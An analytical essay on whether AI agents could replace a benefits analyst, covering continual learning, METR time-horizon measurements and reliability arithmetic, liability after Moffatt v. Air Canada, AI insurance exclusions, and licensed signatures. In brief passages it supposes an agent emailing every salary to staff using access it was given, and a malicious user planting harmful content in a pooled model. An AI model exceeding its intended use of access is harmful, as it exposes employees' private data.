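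The firm has to keep supplying this knowledge, because some of it goes out of date. Hayek's argument is strongest here. An instruction file written in January will not mention an account manager the insurer appoints in June. Other knowledge lasts longer. *Canaries in the Gold Mine* (Babina, He and Jiang, 2026) traces firms' early productivity gains from AI to durable, firm-specific knowledge that firms build up by doing the work. The gains came from jobs that required AI skills, which suggests that for now firms need people to build up this knowledge even when they use AI.

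The evidence best supports treating onboarding as a one-time cost when the knowledge is recorded but hard to find, many workers need it, and it changes slowly. Researchers have shown that agents can recover some unwritten knowledge, but have shown this only in software, where agents can compare their work with a correct version. Requiring an AI system to work from the first day is a stricter standard than employers apply to people. An AI system that needed three months to learn the firm could still take over the analyst's position if it kept learning from its work during that time.

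## Learning on the job

An employee is usually worth more to the employer after a year in a position than in the first month. Part of the gain is general skill, such as quicker work with spreadsheets, that would be useful to any employer. The rest is firm-specific skill, which is worth little elsewhere. By month twelve, for example, a benefits analyst has been through a yearly enrollment period, knows which insurer's invoices tend to be wrong, and writes reports that the finance director no longer sends back.

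It is hard to measure how much people's output rises the longer they stay in a job. People who are bad at a job tend to leave it, so comparing long-serving employees with new ones overstates the value of experience. Following new hires from their first day avoids this problem. DX's figures for new engineers show that their early improvement lasts months, but not how large it is. A June 2026 essay from the Dwarkesh Podcast noted that people often say an employee isn't net productive for the first six months or more, but this is a rule of thumb and not a measured result.

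A language model normally stops improving when its developer releases it. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The weights then stay fixed, even if the model answers a million questions about health insurance. AI researchers call the ability to keep improving from new experience "continual learning".

### Patel's argument about feedback and context

Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, thinks companies get so little ordinary labor out of AI because it lacks continual learning. In a June 2025 essay for the podcast, he described spending probably more than a hundred hours building small AI tools to tidy transcripts, pick out clips and help write essays. He rated the models five out of ten at these tasks. His human editors had become very good by noticing small things and thinking about what the audience liked, but he had no way to give a model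 broad feedback that it would retain. He still paid a person to rewrite transcripts, although Claude 4 Opus could technically do it.

The argument has two premises:

1. People are useful at work mainly because they absorb context and feedback, not because of their raw intelligence.
2. Deployed models do not absorb context and feedback in this way.

*Therefore a model's ability at separate tasks overstates its ability to hold a job.*

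Patel inferred that if AI progress had stopped in June 2025, less than 25 percent of white-collar employment would have disappeared, even if developers had collected much more data on office tasks. The argument is against premise 3 of the case for replacing an employee, which is that AI that can do each task separately can also do them together over months.

The word "mainly" makes Patel's first premise stronger than it needs to be. Firms hire temporary staff and contractors for plenty of work where months of context add little. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, replying under the Dwarkesh Podcast essay, also questions the contrast with intelligence, since many people count how fast someone learns on the job as part of intelligence. It would be enough to say that a worker who never improves after the first month can't hold a position that requires improvement, however clever the worker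 is. The benefits analyst's position is partly like this, because the finance director would tolerate a four-page report once but not every quarter.

The second premise is true of a model's weights, but whether it is true of a whole AI system depends on what other ways the system has to retain what it learns from experience.

### Context and notes

The simplest method is to keep the experience in the context window, the text that a model can take into account at one time. The model itself doesn't change, but it responds differently because it has more information. Patel saw this when writing essays with a model. The model's first few paragraphs were bad, but after he rewrote them and showed it the new version, its suggestions for the next paragraph improved. It lost what it had learned when the session ended.

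A longer context window would postpone the loss. The June 2026 Dwarkesh Podcast essay describes the view that models may not need to update their weights, because an employee's first six months could fit in the window. If the analyst reads and writes 20,000 words each working day, six months would come to about 2.5 million words. In the standard design, a model compares each piece of text with everything before it, so doubling the text roughly quadruples the computing needed for those comparisons. Newer designs need less computing, but the model still has to find the one relevant email among all those words.

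When the context window fills up, the system can replace the older text with a summary. These summaries typically fail by leaving out details. Patel found that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, would often undo an improvement they had worked hard on together because the summary left out the reason for it. An agent doing the analyst's job might likewise "correct" the invoice that always runs a month behind.

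An agent can retain what it learns between tasks by writing notes to a file, which it reads or searches at the start of a later task. This is inexpensive, and a person can read the notes, correct them and pass them to a different model. But a wrong or outdated note can make the agent repeat the same mistake for months. The agent also has to decide what to record before it knows what will matter.

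Patel doubts that notes could ever be enough for whole jobs. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (2026), he imagines a line of students who have never played the saxophone. Each one tries, fails, and writes advice for the next. He thinks no student will play well on the first attempt, however long the line is, because the experience has to get into the player's own brain.

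The saxophone comparison works for skills that people can't put into words, but playing the saxophone is unusually physical. Much of what the analyst learns in a year can be stated in a sentence, such as which approvals the payroll manager handles. A model given that sentence also starts with more skill than a beginner, since it can already reconcile an invoice. Patel's own work is closer to playing the saxophone, because an editor has to develop a sense of what makes a good clip.

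### Changing the weights

Developers can also continue to train a model after release. In supervised fine-tuning, they adjust the weights to make the model more likely to produce a set of example answers. In reinforcement learning, they reward the model's good attempts. Either method could give the model a habit, so that it doesn't have to look up what to do.

Some companies already do this quickly. The AI researcher Charlie O'Neill reportedly said that every five hours, the coding company Cursor checks the latest version of its model, Composer, on internal tests, releases it if it has improved and discards it if it hasn't. He was speaking in Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, and his account here comes from 张's Chinese report on the conversation, *我们距离RSI还有多远*.

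That loop improves one product for all its users. O'Neill saw more trouble with many small updates for a single company or task. After several hundred of them, fine-tuned models suffer "catastrophic forgetting", losing general abilities they had learned earlier. Reinforcement learning changes the weights much less, so it preserves more of these abilities but adds little new knowledge. Millidge described this as a conflict between plasticity and stability. If developers keep training a model, it eventually stops improving and they have to start again with a new one.

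Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has an interest in saying so, because he and Khurram Javed founded a company to build agents that learn continuously. They want such agents because they think the world is so much more complex than any agent that the agent's approximations of it will always need updating, and this reasoning applies well to offices.

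Another difficulty is that an employer can offer an AI few examples to train on. After the finance director complains about one long report, a good analyst writes shorter ones. AI researchers call the ability to learn much from few examples "sample efficiency". Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI* expresses doubt that AI's sample efficiency has improved much in recent years, and attributes most of the progress in AI to more and better data.

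Finally, a firm with its own weights has to pay to run them. Computing is cheap when thousands of requests share one set of weights, and Patel estimates that running a private set for a single stream of work might use the hardware more than a hundred times less efficiently. If the analyst's work cost $5 a day on a shared model, it would cost $500 at a hundred times the price, more than the roughly $300 that a benefits specialist on median pay earns per working day. Firms could avoid much of this cost by training an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the shared ones, if an adapter can hold what the system needs to learn.

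### Do agents get better with practice?

Tests such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index start every task afresh, so they can't measure learning. To measure it, researchers could give an agent a series of related tasks at one employer and give a second copy the same series, but erase its memory before each task. Any difference between the two copies on the later tasks would be the effect of experience.

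Jiang and colleagues' 2026 experiment with undocumented software conventions comes close to this design because it compared agents with and without lessons from practice on the same code. The lessons were text, and the models' weights never changed. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained 13 percentage points, but only about 5 of them came from practice itself. Qwen3.6-Plus gained almost nothing from the full method.

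Saved text can make an agent better at working in a particular place, and how much better depends heavily on the model. This is evidence against the strong claim that notes don't help. But the agents practiced first and then attempted the tasks, so we can't tell from this whether an agent would keep improving from month two to month twelve.

Wei and colleagues' training on simulated organizations changed the weights, but the developers prepared the material in advance. The gains are therefore evidence that models can be trained for office work in general, but not that a model can learn from its own mistakes at a particular firm.

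### Is learning what AI lacks?

Greenblatt agrees with Patel that learning on the job is very useful, but thinks models mostly failed for other reasons in 2025. When programming without help, they could not match a person who had three hours, usually because they were bad agents or simply confused. He also sees no difference in kind between reinforcement learning and the way people learn at work. People notice that something went well or badly, sometimes because a colleague tells them, and adjust. Models are worse at judging their own work and need more examples, but both weaknesses are shrinking. He thought ordinary fine-tuning with some reinforcement learning would probably have been enough for the podcast's transcripts and clips.

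The writer Zvi Mowshowitz makes a more practical objection in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, arguing that much of the trouble comes from too little work on tools and setup. In another reply under the 2025 essay, a commenter who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress, expects continual learning to arrive gradually, as developers add a training run on real work every week and later every day.

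Events since then have partly tested Greenblatt's point. Models now often finish programming tasks that take a skilled person a day or more, so the weaknesses he described have become much smaller. If they had been the only obstacle to editing a podcast, a model should now be able to do that job. But in November 2026, Patel still found that GPT-6 could not be his video editor (*Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*). This is one employer's experience of one job, and editing video also requires visual skill, which language models are weaker at. Epoch AI's design test suggests a similar gap. Fable 5.1 received many examples of the house style and still made a cluttered chart, so having the right examples in the context window evidently doesn't ensure that a model learns from them.

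### A worker with no memory and perfect notes

A hypothetical model never learns. Its weights stay fixed, but its developer replaces it with a better model every few months, and it starts each day with notes that are complete, current and organized so that it finds what it needs.

For much office work, the employer might not notice that the models weren't learning, because the notes would grow all year and the system would have more information to use in month twelve than in month one. The notes could also include examples, such as 50 old reports with the finance director's comments. The model would pick up the director's preferences from these, much as Patel's did within a session, but it would lose them each night and have to pick them up again the next morning.

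Which jobs it could hold depends on how much of the necessary experience fits into words and examples. The following judgments consider learning alone, and assume that the model can do the individual tasks:

| Remote job | Could it hold the job? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll clerk | Very probably | People can write down the rules, exceptions and open cases |
| Benefits analyst | Probably | Most of the firm's habits fit in a sentence, and the notes can describe how past disputes ended |
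| Video editor for one show | Uncertain | The host can't fully explain what makes a good clip, so the model has to infer it from examples |
| Scientist pursuing one new idea for years | Doubtful | The work depends on a growing understanding that the scientist may be unable to record |

Regularly replacing the model would help in a different way from experience. A better model has no more information about the 400-person firm than the old one did, but it might need five examples of a good report instead of 50. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* predicted in 2025 that frequent releases would come to feel like continual learning. Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill expect the interval between releases to shrink from about three months to weeks, days and eventually hours, at which point they would consider the problem solved.

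Notes even have an advantage over learned weights, because a successor can read them. Patel expects that once models learn from their users, switching suppliers will be like firing an employee with months of context and hiring a new intern.

The perfect notes are the unrealistic part of the example. If a colleague had to spend an hour every evening writing them, a person would still be doing part of the job. If the model writes them, it has to work out what later instances will need, and Claude Code's summaries show how easily the reason for a decision gets left out.

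### What one copy learns, all can have

An AI system could also learn from copies of itself at other employers. If copies of one model did the benefits analyst's job at 1,000 firms, and each handled two late forms for newborns a year, together they would handle 2,000 a year, which would take a single analyst 1,000 years. Patel suggested in a 2025 essay that a model pooling its experience this way would in effect be learning every job in the economy at once, and might quickly become superhuman without further advances in its design.

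Pooling helps less with knowledge specific to one firm, and the firm may not want to share it. Patel acknowledged in August 2026 that combining many separately trained sets of weights into one is harder than updating each of them. Pooling would also spread wrong lessons as easily as right ones, and a malicious user could try to plant something harmful in the shared model. Patel had already become less confident of a sudden leap by December 2025, when an essay quoted on the Dwarkesh Podcast site predicted that some company would release a weak early version of learning on the job and that human-level learning would take another 5 to 10 years.

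### Why Patel now expects change sooner

Patel has since come to expect AI that matches the best human experts in every field much sooner. *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) cites AI's rapid progress in mathematics as a major reason. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. By the autumn of 2026, one had solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. Patel thinks these abilities suit AI research even better than mathematics. Mathematicians care most about new concepts, which AI has rarely produced, while AI companies want any method that makes training more efficient or models smarter, and can test whether it works.

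None of this requires current models to learn on the job, and Patel still says that their lack of basic learning abilities makes them less productive. But he has changed his mind about how AI will acquire those abilities. He used to find it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could work out how to build a system that has it. He now expects automated AI researchers to make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and the resulting systems to be capable in the general way that people are.

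The new view therefore depends on whether automated research can improve how models learn. Patel proposes measures researchers could aim at, such as how fast a model masters a video game it has never seen. That is a reasonable test of sample efficiency, but a game shows the score immediately, while the 400-person firm might take months to discover a mistake in a retirement contribution.

Nathan Lambert, who studies how developers train models, expects the acceleration to be mostly in engineering. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026), he argues that this will make experiments much easier without making models dramatically different. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* accepts that AI will match human researchers while still generalizing less well and learning less from each example, but expects its speed and number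 of copies to help compensate. If better engineering and more copies can produce a system that learns from a few corrections, AI could quickly go from being unable to edit Patel's videos to learning almost any remote job. But if such learning needs a new kind of model, AI research could speed up greatly and Patel would still need a human editor.

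## Task time horizons and the length of real jobs

A job can last for years, while most tasks in AI tests take a person hours or days. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures an AI's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the AI can complete with a given probability, usually 50 or 80 percent. Horizons have grown from seconds to days, but even a long horizon may not mean that an AI can do a whole job.

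### How METR calculates a time horizon

The method comes from Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Longer ones include fixing the input files of a molecular simulation (9 minutes) and speeding up a program that tests trading strategies (8 hours). A computer scores every task. The calculation has three steps:

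1. **Time people.** METR paid skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks. A task's length is the average time of the attempts that succeeded (the geometric mean, which very slow attempts affect less). For 21 tasks without such timings, the researchers estimated the length.
2. **Test the AI.** An AI agent attempts each task about eight times, and each attempt counts as a success or a failure.
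3. **Fit a curve.** The researchers fit a curve that relates the agent's success rate to the logarithm of task length. The 50 percent horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

The curve has this formula:

probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the agent's 50 percent horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability, and σ(0) is 0.5, so the agent has a 50 percent chance of completing a task of length h. Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of two hours might therefore have an 80 percent horizon of 24 minutes, a fifth as long. Because the curve is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, the same agent should complete about 20 percent of ten-hour tasks,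 which are five times as long as its 50 percent horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. An employer using such an agent would do better to find out which tasks it can do than to assume it has an even chance on each.

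### Current figures and how precise they are

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to early 2025. Growth has since sped up. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes a rise from about 5 to about 12 hours between two Claude models released two and a half months apart. METR published new results in November 2026, and Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the doubling time as about 3.6 months.

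| AI model | 50 percent time horizon | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| o3 (April 2025) | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | About 5 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | About 12 hours | Cotra |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | About a working week | Faisal |

The figure for GPT-6 Astra is presumably a 50 percent horizon like the others, since that is METR's headline measure. The 80 percent horizons are much shorter but have also risen quickly. The longest of them was 1.5 hours on April 20, 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On May 8, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 80 percent horizon at 3 hours 6 minutes.

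By then, METR was running out of tasks that were hard enough. In January 2026 it had enlarged the set from 170 to 228 tasks and more than doubled the number that take people at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. Even so, METR (2026) acknowledged that the latest models could do all but a few of the tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

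The November results, which METR published as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, extend the range with much longer tasks. But Faisal reports that the human completion times for the new tasks are mostly estimates. The claim that AI can do a week's work therefore depends on judgments about how long people would take. Using estimates is understandable, since timing many experts for a week or more each would be very expensive.

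In a March 2026 note on its assumptions, METR (2026) found that other reasonable curves would lower recent 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent and raise 80 percent horizons by up to 100 percent. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, looked at errors in the human timings. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic timing error as large as the usual difference between people could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, so the pace of improvement on these tasks is much better established than any one model's horizon.

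Some doublings of the time horizon can be harder than others, even when the doubling time is steady. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for AI, while difficulty rose steadily with length outside that range. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although each is a tenfold increase.

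### One long task or many short ones

Comparing a time horizon with a job requires deciding how long the job is as a task. METR defines a task as a coherent unit of work that doesn't easily split into independent parts. By this definition, 1,000 one-hour math problems are a one-hour task repeated 1,000 times, because 1,000 people could each take one. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts.

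On one reading, the benefits analyst's job is a single task that lasts as long as the analyst stays. A year of it takes about 2,000 hours, or 50 working weeks, far beyond any current horizon. Consistent with this reading, Kwa and colleagues chose one month, or 167 working hours, as a milestone because new employees begin to finish onboarding and produce value after about that long. An AI with a one-month horizon might therefore be able to learn an organization as an employee does.

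This reading suits work that builds up over months. The firm chose its plans based on the analyst's cost models, and the guides for the yearly enrollment period depend on that choice. But the year's work has no single output that could pass or fail. The analyst could misplace an enrollment form in March and correct the record in April without having failed the year.

On another reading, the job is a series of short tasks. The analyst reconciles an invoice in an hour and answers a question about coverage in minutes. Since the longest time horizons are now measured in days, task length would no longer be an obstacle.

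That is too generous, because later tasks depend on earlier ones. If the analyst enters a wrong hiring date in January, the retirement contributions may be wrong after every pay run, and so may the year-end data for the federal filing. A firm could not give each task to a different stranger, as it could with the math problems, because each stranger would need to know what the others had done.

Most of an analyst's work consists of short tasks, but some problems carry over from one task to the next for months. How well an AI system would do this work depends on how often it makes mistakes and how far they spread before someone notices.

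### Reliability over a day, a week and a year

The philosopher Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to estimate how often agents fail. He found that METR's early results roughly fit a constant failure rate, meaning that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of work, counted in the time a person would need. If H is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is:

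probability of success = 0.5^(t/H)

H works like the half-life of a radioactive substance. An agent with a 50 percent chance of completing Monday's work has a 25 percent chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. This could explain why an agent that can do one day's work can't necessarily do two days' work in a row.

The length of task that an agent completes with some other probability p is H × ln(p)/ln(0.5). For a horizon of 16 hours, this gives:

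- an 80 percent horizon of 16 × 0.322, or about 5.2 hours
- a 99 percent horizon of 16 × 0.0145, or about 14 minutes

To have a 99 percent chance of getting through an eight-hour day, an agent would need a 50 percent horizon of 8/0.0145, or about 550 hours. The following table applies the formula to longer periods:

| 50 percent horizon | 8-hour day | 40-hour week | 167-hour month | 2,000-hour year | Average failures per year |
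|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours | 71% | 18% | 0.07% | Practically 0 | 87 |
| 40 hours | 87% | 50% | 6% | Practically 0 | 35 |
| 550 hours | 99% | 95% | 81% | 8% | 2.5 |

The percentages assume that each period is one long task that a single failure would ruin. The last column assumes that the year is ongoing work in which the agent carries on after each failure, so the average number of failures is 2,000 × ln(2)/H. An AI system with a 550-hour horizon would almost certainly fail a year-long task, but as a benefits analyst it would fail two or three times a year, which many firms would tolerate in a person.

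Ord's formula is simpler than METR's curve and fits METR's early data about as well. It predicts that the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the data Ord used, was about a quarter, a difference he considers within the margin of error.

The two curves differ more at high reliability. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of 16 hours, Ord's curve puts the 99 percent horizon at 14 minutes. METR's curve puts it at under 5 minutes if the 80 percent horizon is a fifth of the 50 percent one. Both figures are extrapolations. METR does not publish 99 percent horizons because measuring them would require many more tasks, most of them very short. The figures suggest that an agent that usually finishes long tasks may still be too unreliable for short ones that have to be right, but they don't establish exactly how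 unreliable it is.

### Mistakes that someone can repair

Ord's formula works best when a task has many steps and failing any one of them ruins the whole task. In an office, people and software often catch a mistake before it does much harm. If checks catch and repair half of an agent's mistakes, its failure rate halves and its effective horizon doubles. To raise a 40-hour horizon to 550 hours, the checks would have to catch and repair about 93 percent of mistakes.

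The AI system could replace the analyst only if software did most of this checking, as when a payroll program rejects an impossible date. Some mistakes, such as a missed legal deadline, also cannot be corrected.

Agents have also become better at catching their own mistakes. Kwa and colleagues compared samples of failed attempts by an older version of GPT-4 and the newer o1. GPT-4 kept repeating an action that didn't work in 12 of its 31 failures, while o1 did so in 2 of 32. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with 8 for GPT-4, though the tasks o1 failed were harder.

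Human professionals also fail at many of METR's tasks. They succeeded in 286 of 558 attempts, excluding tasks that take only seconds. Ord notes that their success rate was about 50 percent on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hourly failure rate would then predict about 6 percent at 12 hours, but the professionals still succeeded more than 20 percent of the time. They may have been better than AI agents at recovering from mistakes, but combining the results of strong and weak performers would produce the same pattern.

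By METR's method, these professionals had a 50 percent horizon of roughly an hour and a half on unfamiliar work, yet people like them hold demanding jobs for years. Real jobs must be more forgiving than the tests, or people must be much more reliable at work they know. Requiring a 550-hour horizon before calling an AI system employable would therefore be unreasonable. For the same reason, a longer horizon than these professionals had does not show that a system can hold their jobs.

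### Length and difficulty on the Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index by how long the professional had taken and found that the models' success rates stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The calculations above assume that success rates fall as tasks get longer. Without that decline, there is no length at which success falls to 50 percent, so researchers cannot calculate a meaningful time horizon for these projects.

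Current AI models still can't do some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing music or playtesting a real-time game. In minutes, they can finish other work that would take a person hours, including some digital art and programming.

These results are strong evidence against using one horizon for all remote work, but they don't show that length never matters. Even the best model succeeded on only about one project in six, which is too few successes to estimate well how success changes with length. Longer projects might also be harder within each field, but differences between fields could hide the effect. METR found similar exponential growth in several fields but very different horizons, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. The analyst moves between spreadsheets, letters and phone calls in a single morning,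 so no single value of H would describe an AI system doing that job.

### Messy tasks, familiar work and acceptable results

METR's tasks are also tidier than most office work, with clear instructions and a definite test of success. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer ones on 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether the task was novel, resources were limited or the situation could change during the work. Among tasks of the same length, AI did worse on the messier ones. But its performance improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks, which counts against the view that AI is progressing only on tidy problems. A computer could score even the messiest of these tasks, however, so the result may not extend to work that only a person can judge.

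Another difference is that METR times people who are new to the material. In a small test on METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers to fix problems. AI agents performed about as well as expected from the contractors' times, but worse than expected from the maintainers' times.

The time an employee spends on a task is therefore the wrong number to compare with an AI's horizon. If the benefits analyst needs four hours to discover that payroll has changed a code, a newcomer would need 20 to 72 hours at the same ratios, and an AI without the analyst's knowledge of the firm would face a task of that length. Good notes could shorten the task for the AI, as they would for a human newcomer.

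Automatic scoring also makes AI look more useful than it is. METR reports that agents perform substantially worse when evaluators judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automated tests. A program can pass every test and still be so poorly documented that its maintainers would not accept it. Similarly, the finance director would send back the analyst's reconciliation if the total were correct but the adjustments were not explained.

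For its November results, METR added tasks that depend on judgment. In one, models designed new tests of AI for METR to use. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Models are therefore improving at this kind of work, but there are too few of these tasks to estimate how fast.

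AI companies have begun to measure how well agents do tasks assigned by the companies' own staff. OpenAI did so in *Research acceleration* (2026), and Faisal reports that its models did worse on employees' tasks than on METR's original ones. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) uses such data to compare 80 percent time horizons inside OpenAI and Google with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal gives Naam's internal figures as about 16 minutes for OpenAI and 9 minutes for Google.

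Part of this gap may come from how people measured the tasks. If the companies counted the time experienced employees would need, METR's comparison of contractors and maintainers suggests that this alone could make the horizons 5 to 18 times shorter. The extrapolated horizons would then still be roughly two to eight times too long. Employees may also have assigned some tasks that nobody could do, an objection Naam addresses. Even so, the gap is a good reason not to assume that an agent with a horizon of several hours on METR's tasks can work for several hours on whatever a colleague sends it.

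METR does not treat better results on checkable tasks as proof that AI can do the whole job. METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on such tasks but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research and development, the field METR's tasks resemble most. METR's time horizons are weaker evidence about a benefits analyst's job, which has little in common with the software tasks on which METR timed professionals.

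## Accountability, credentials and trust

Suppose an AI system could do the benefits analyst's work for years as reliably as a good analyst does. The 400-person firm might still lose something it gets from an employee. Premise 4 in the argument for replacement is that an employer needs nothing beyond performed tasks, but employees also answer for their work. That can mean four different things, and AI agents lack them for different reasons:

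| What an employee carries | Why an AI agent lacks it | Can the firm supply it instead? |
|---|---|---|
| Legal responsibility for harm | By law: nobody can sue a piece of software | Yes, and it usually does so already |
| A license or other credential | By law: states license people | Yes, if it employs a license holder who will take responsibility |
| Exposure to sanction, such as dismissal, a ruined reputation or prosecution | Partly by law, and perhaps partly by nature | Partly, since courts and customers can punish the firm and its software vendor |
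| A track record that others can rely on | By present practice: the systems are new and change often | Only by letting the system build one under supervision |

### Who pays for a mistake

Someone is legally responsible for a loss if a court can order them to pay for it. A court can't order an AI agent to pay, because the agent owns nothing and has no legal standing. This is due to the law rather than the nature of AI, since people can sue companies, which aren't human either. It makes less difference to an employer, because American and Canadian firms are generally liable for what their employees do in the course of their work. If an analyst misfiled a form and a family lost its health coverage as a result, the analyst probably couldn't afford to compensate them.

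In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline tried to avoid this kind of liability for a chatbot and lost. After a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. According to the chatbot, travelers could apply up to 90 days after buying a ticket, even if they had already flown, but according to another page of the same website, they could not apply after traveling. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week of the first booking, but got no refund.

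Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this as a claim that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" and called that remarkable. The chatbot was part of the website, and customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. Air Canada had to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

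On a mailing list for legal scholars, Steve Hedley called *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149* a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Low (2024) replied that the tribunal must be right about the chatbot. A firm can make statements with any technology it likes, but it should expect to be liable if they are false.

The tribunal held Air Canada liable because it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, so an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might have won. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them. A firm that could show its terms to a court might do better. Still, an employer that replaces an analyst with an AI system should expect to answer for what the system tells its staff.

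### What insurers will cover

Firms pass much of this risk to insurers. If an insurer covers a person's errors but not an AI agent's, a firm that replaces the person with an agent has to bear the risk itself.

Some American insurers are preparing to exclude AI from business liability policies. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three standard exclusions. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes libel) arising from generative AI. The other two each remove part of that cover. More and more insurers are asking state regulators for permission to use these exclusions. An insurer with permission can add one when a policy comes up for renewal, so a firm could lose its cover at short notice, as the law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *Old policies for new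 technology*. The firm adds that some insurers cap payouts for AI-related losses or require customers to disclose how they use and govern AI.

These exclusions would not affect most of the benefits analyst's mistakes, which cost people money but don't injure anyone. Insurance against computer attacks is closer to the risks of an agent with payroll access, but most such policies pay after a security event, such as a break-in. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) points out that an agent can cause a loss while using access the firm deliberately gave it. If the agent emailed everyone's salary to the whole staff, there would be no attacker and perhaps no unauthorized access.

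Firms can also buy insurance designed for AI. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL sell policies that cover risks such as false output. ElevenLabs, which sells AI agents that talk to customers, advertises that businesses can now insure against an agent giving a customer wrong information. Some British insurers have begun to say explicitly that their ordinary policies cover AI, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

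All these insurers have little experience on which to base a price. The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh told investors that there had been very few claims so far (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh earns money by arranging insurance, so it has reason to oppose broad exclusions, but the small number of claims supports its view that insurers don't yet know enough to justify them. Insurers could price AI's errors more easily if they had more claims to study, even if AI didn't improve.

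### Work that needs a person's signature

Some documents need the signature of a particular kind of person. Form 5500, the yearly federal report on an American retirement plan, includes a declaration under penalty of perjury and a space for the name of the individual signing as plan administrator. At the analyst's firm, the head of human resources signs it. The analyst assembles the data, and an AI system could do that without changing who signs.

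The requirement matters more when the employee *is* the signatory, as a doctor is for a prescription. Utah has been testing what happens when AI does this part of a doctor's work. As Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports, the state let the company Nolla Health use AI to write patients' first prescriptions for acne, for a fee that starts at $4.99 a month. The pilot ends on October 5, 2027. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives its three stages:

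1. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient gets it.
2. In a stage that covers 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions on its own, and a physician reviews them afterward, every day.
3. After that, a physician reviews a sample every week.

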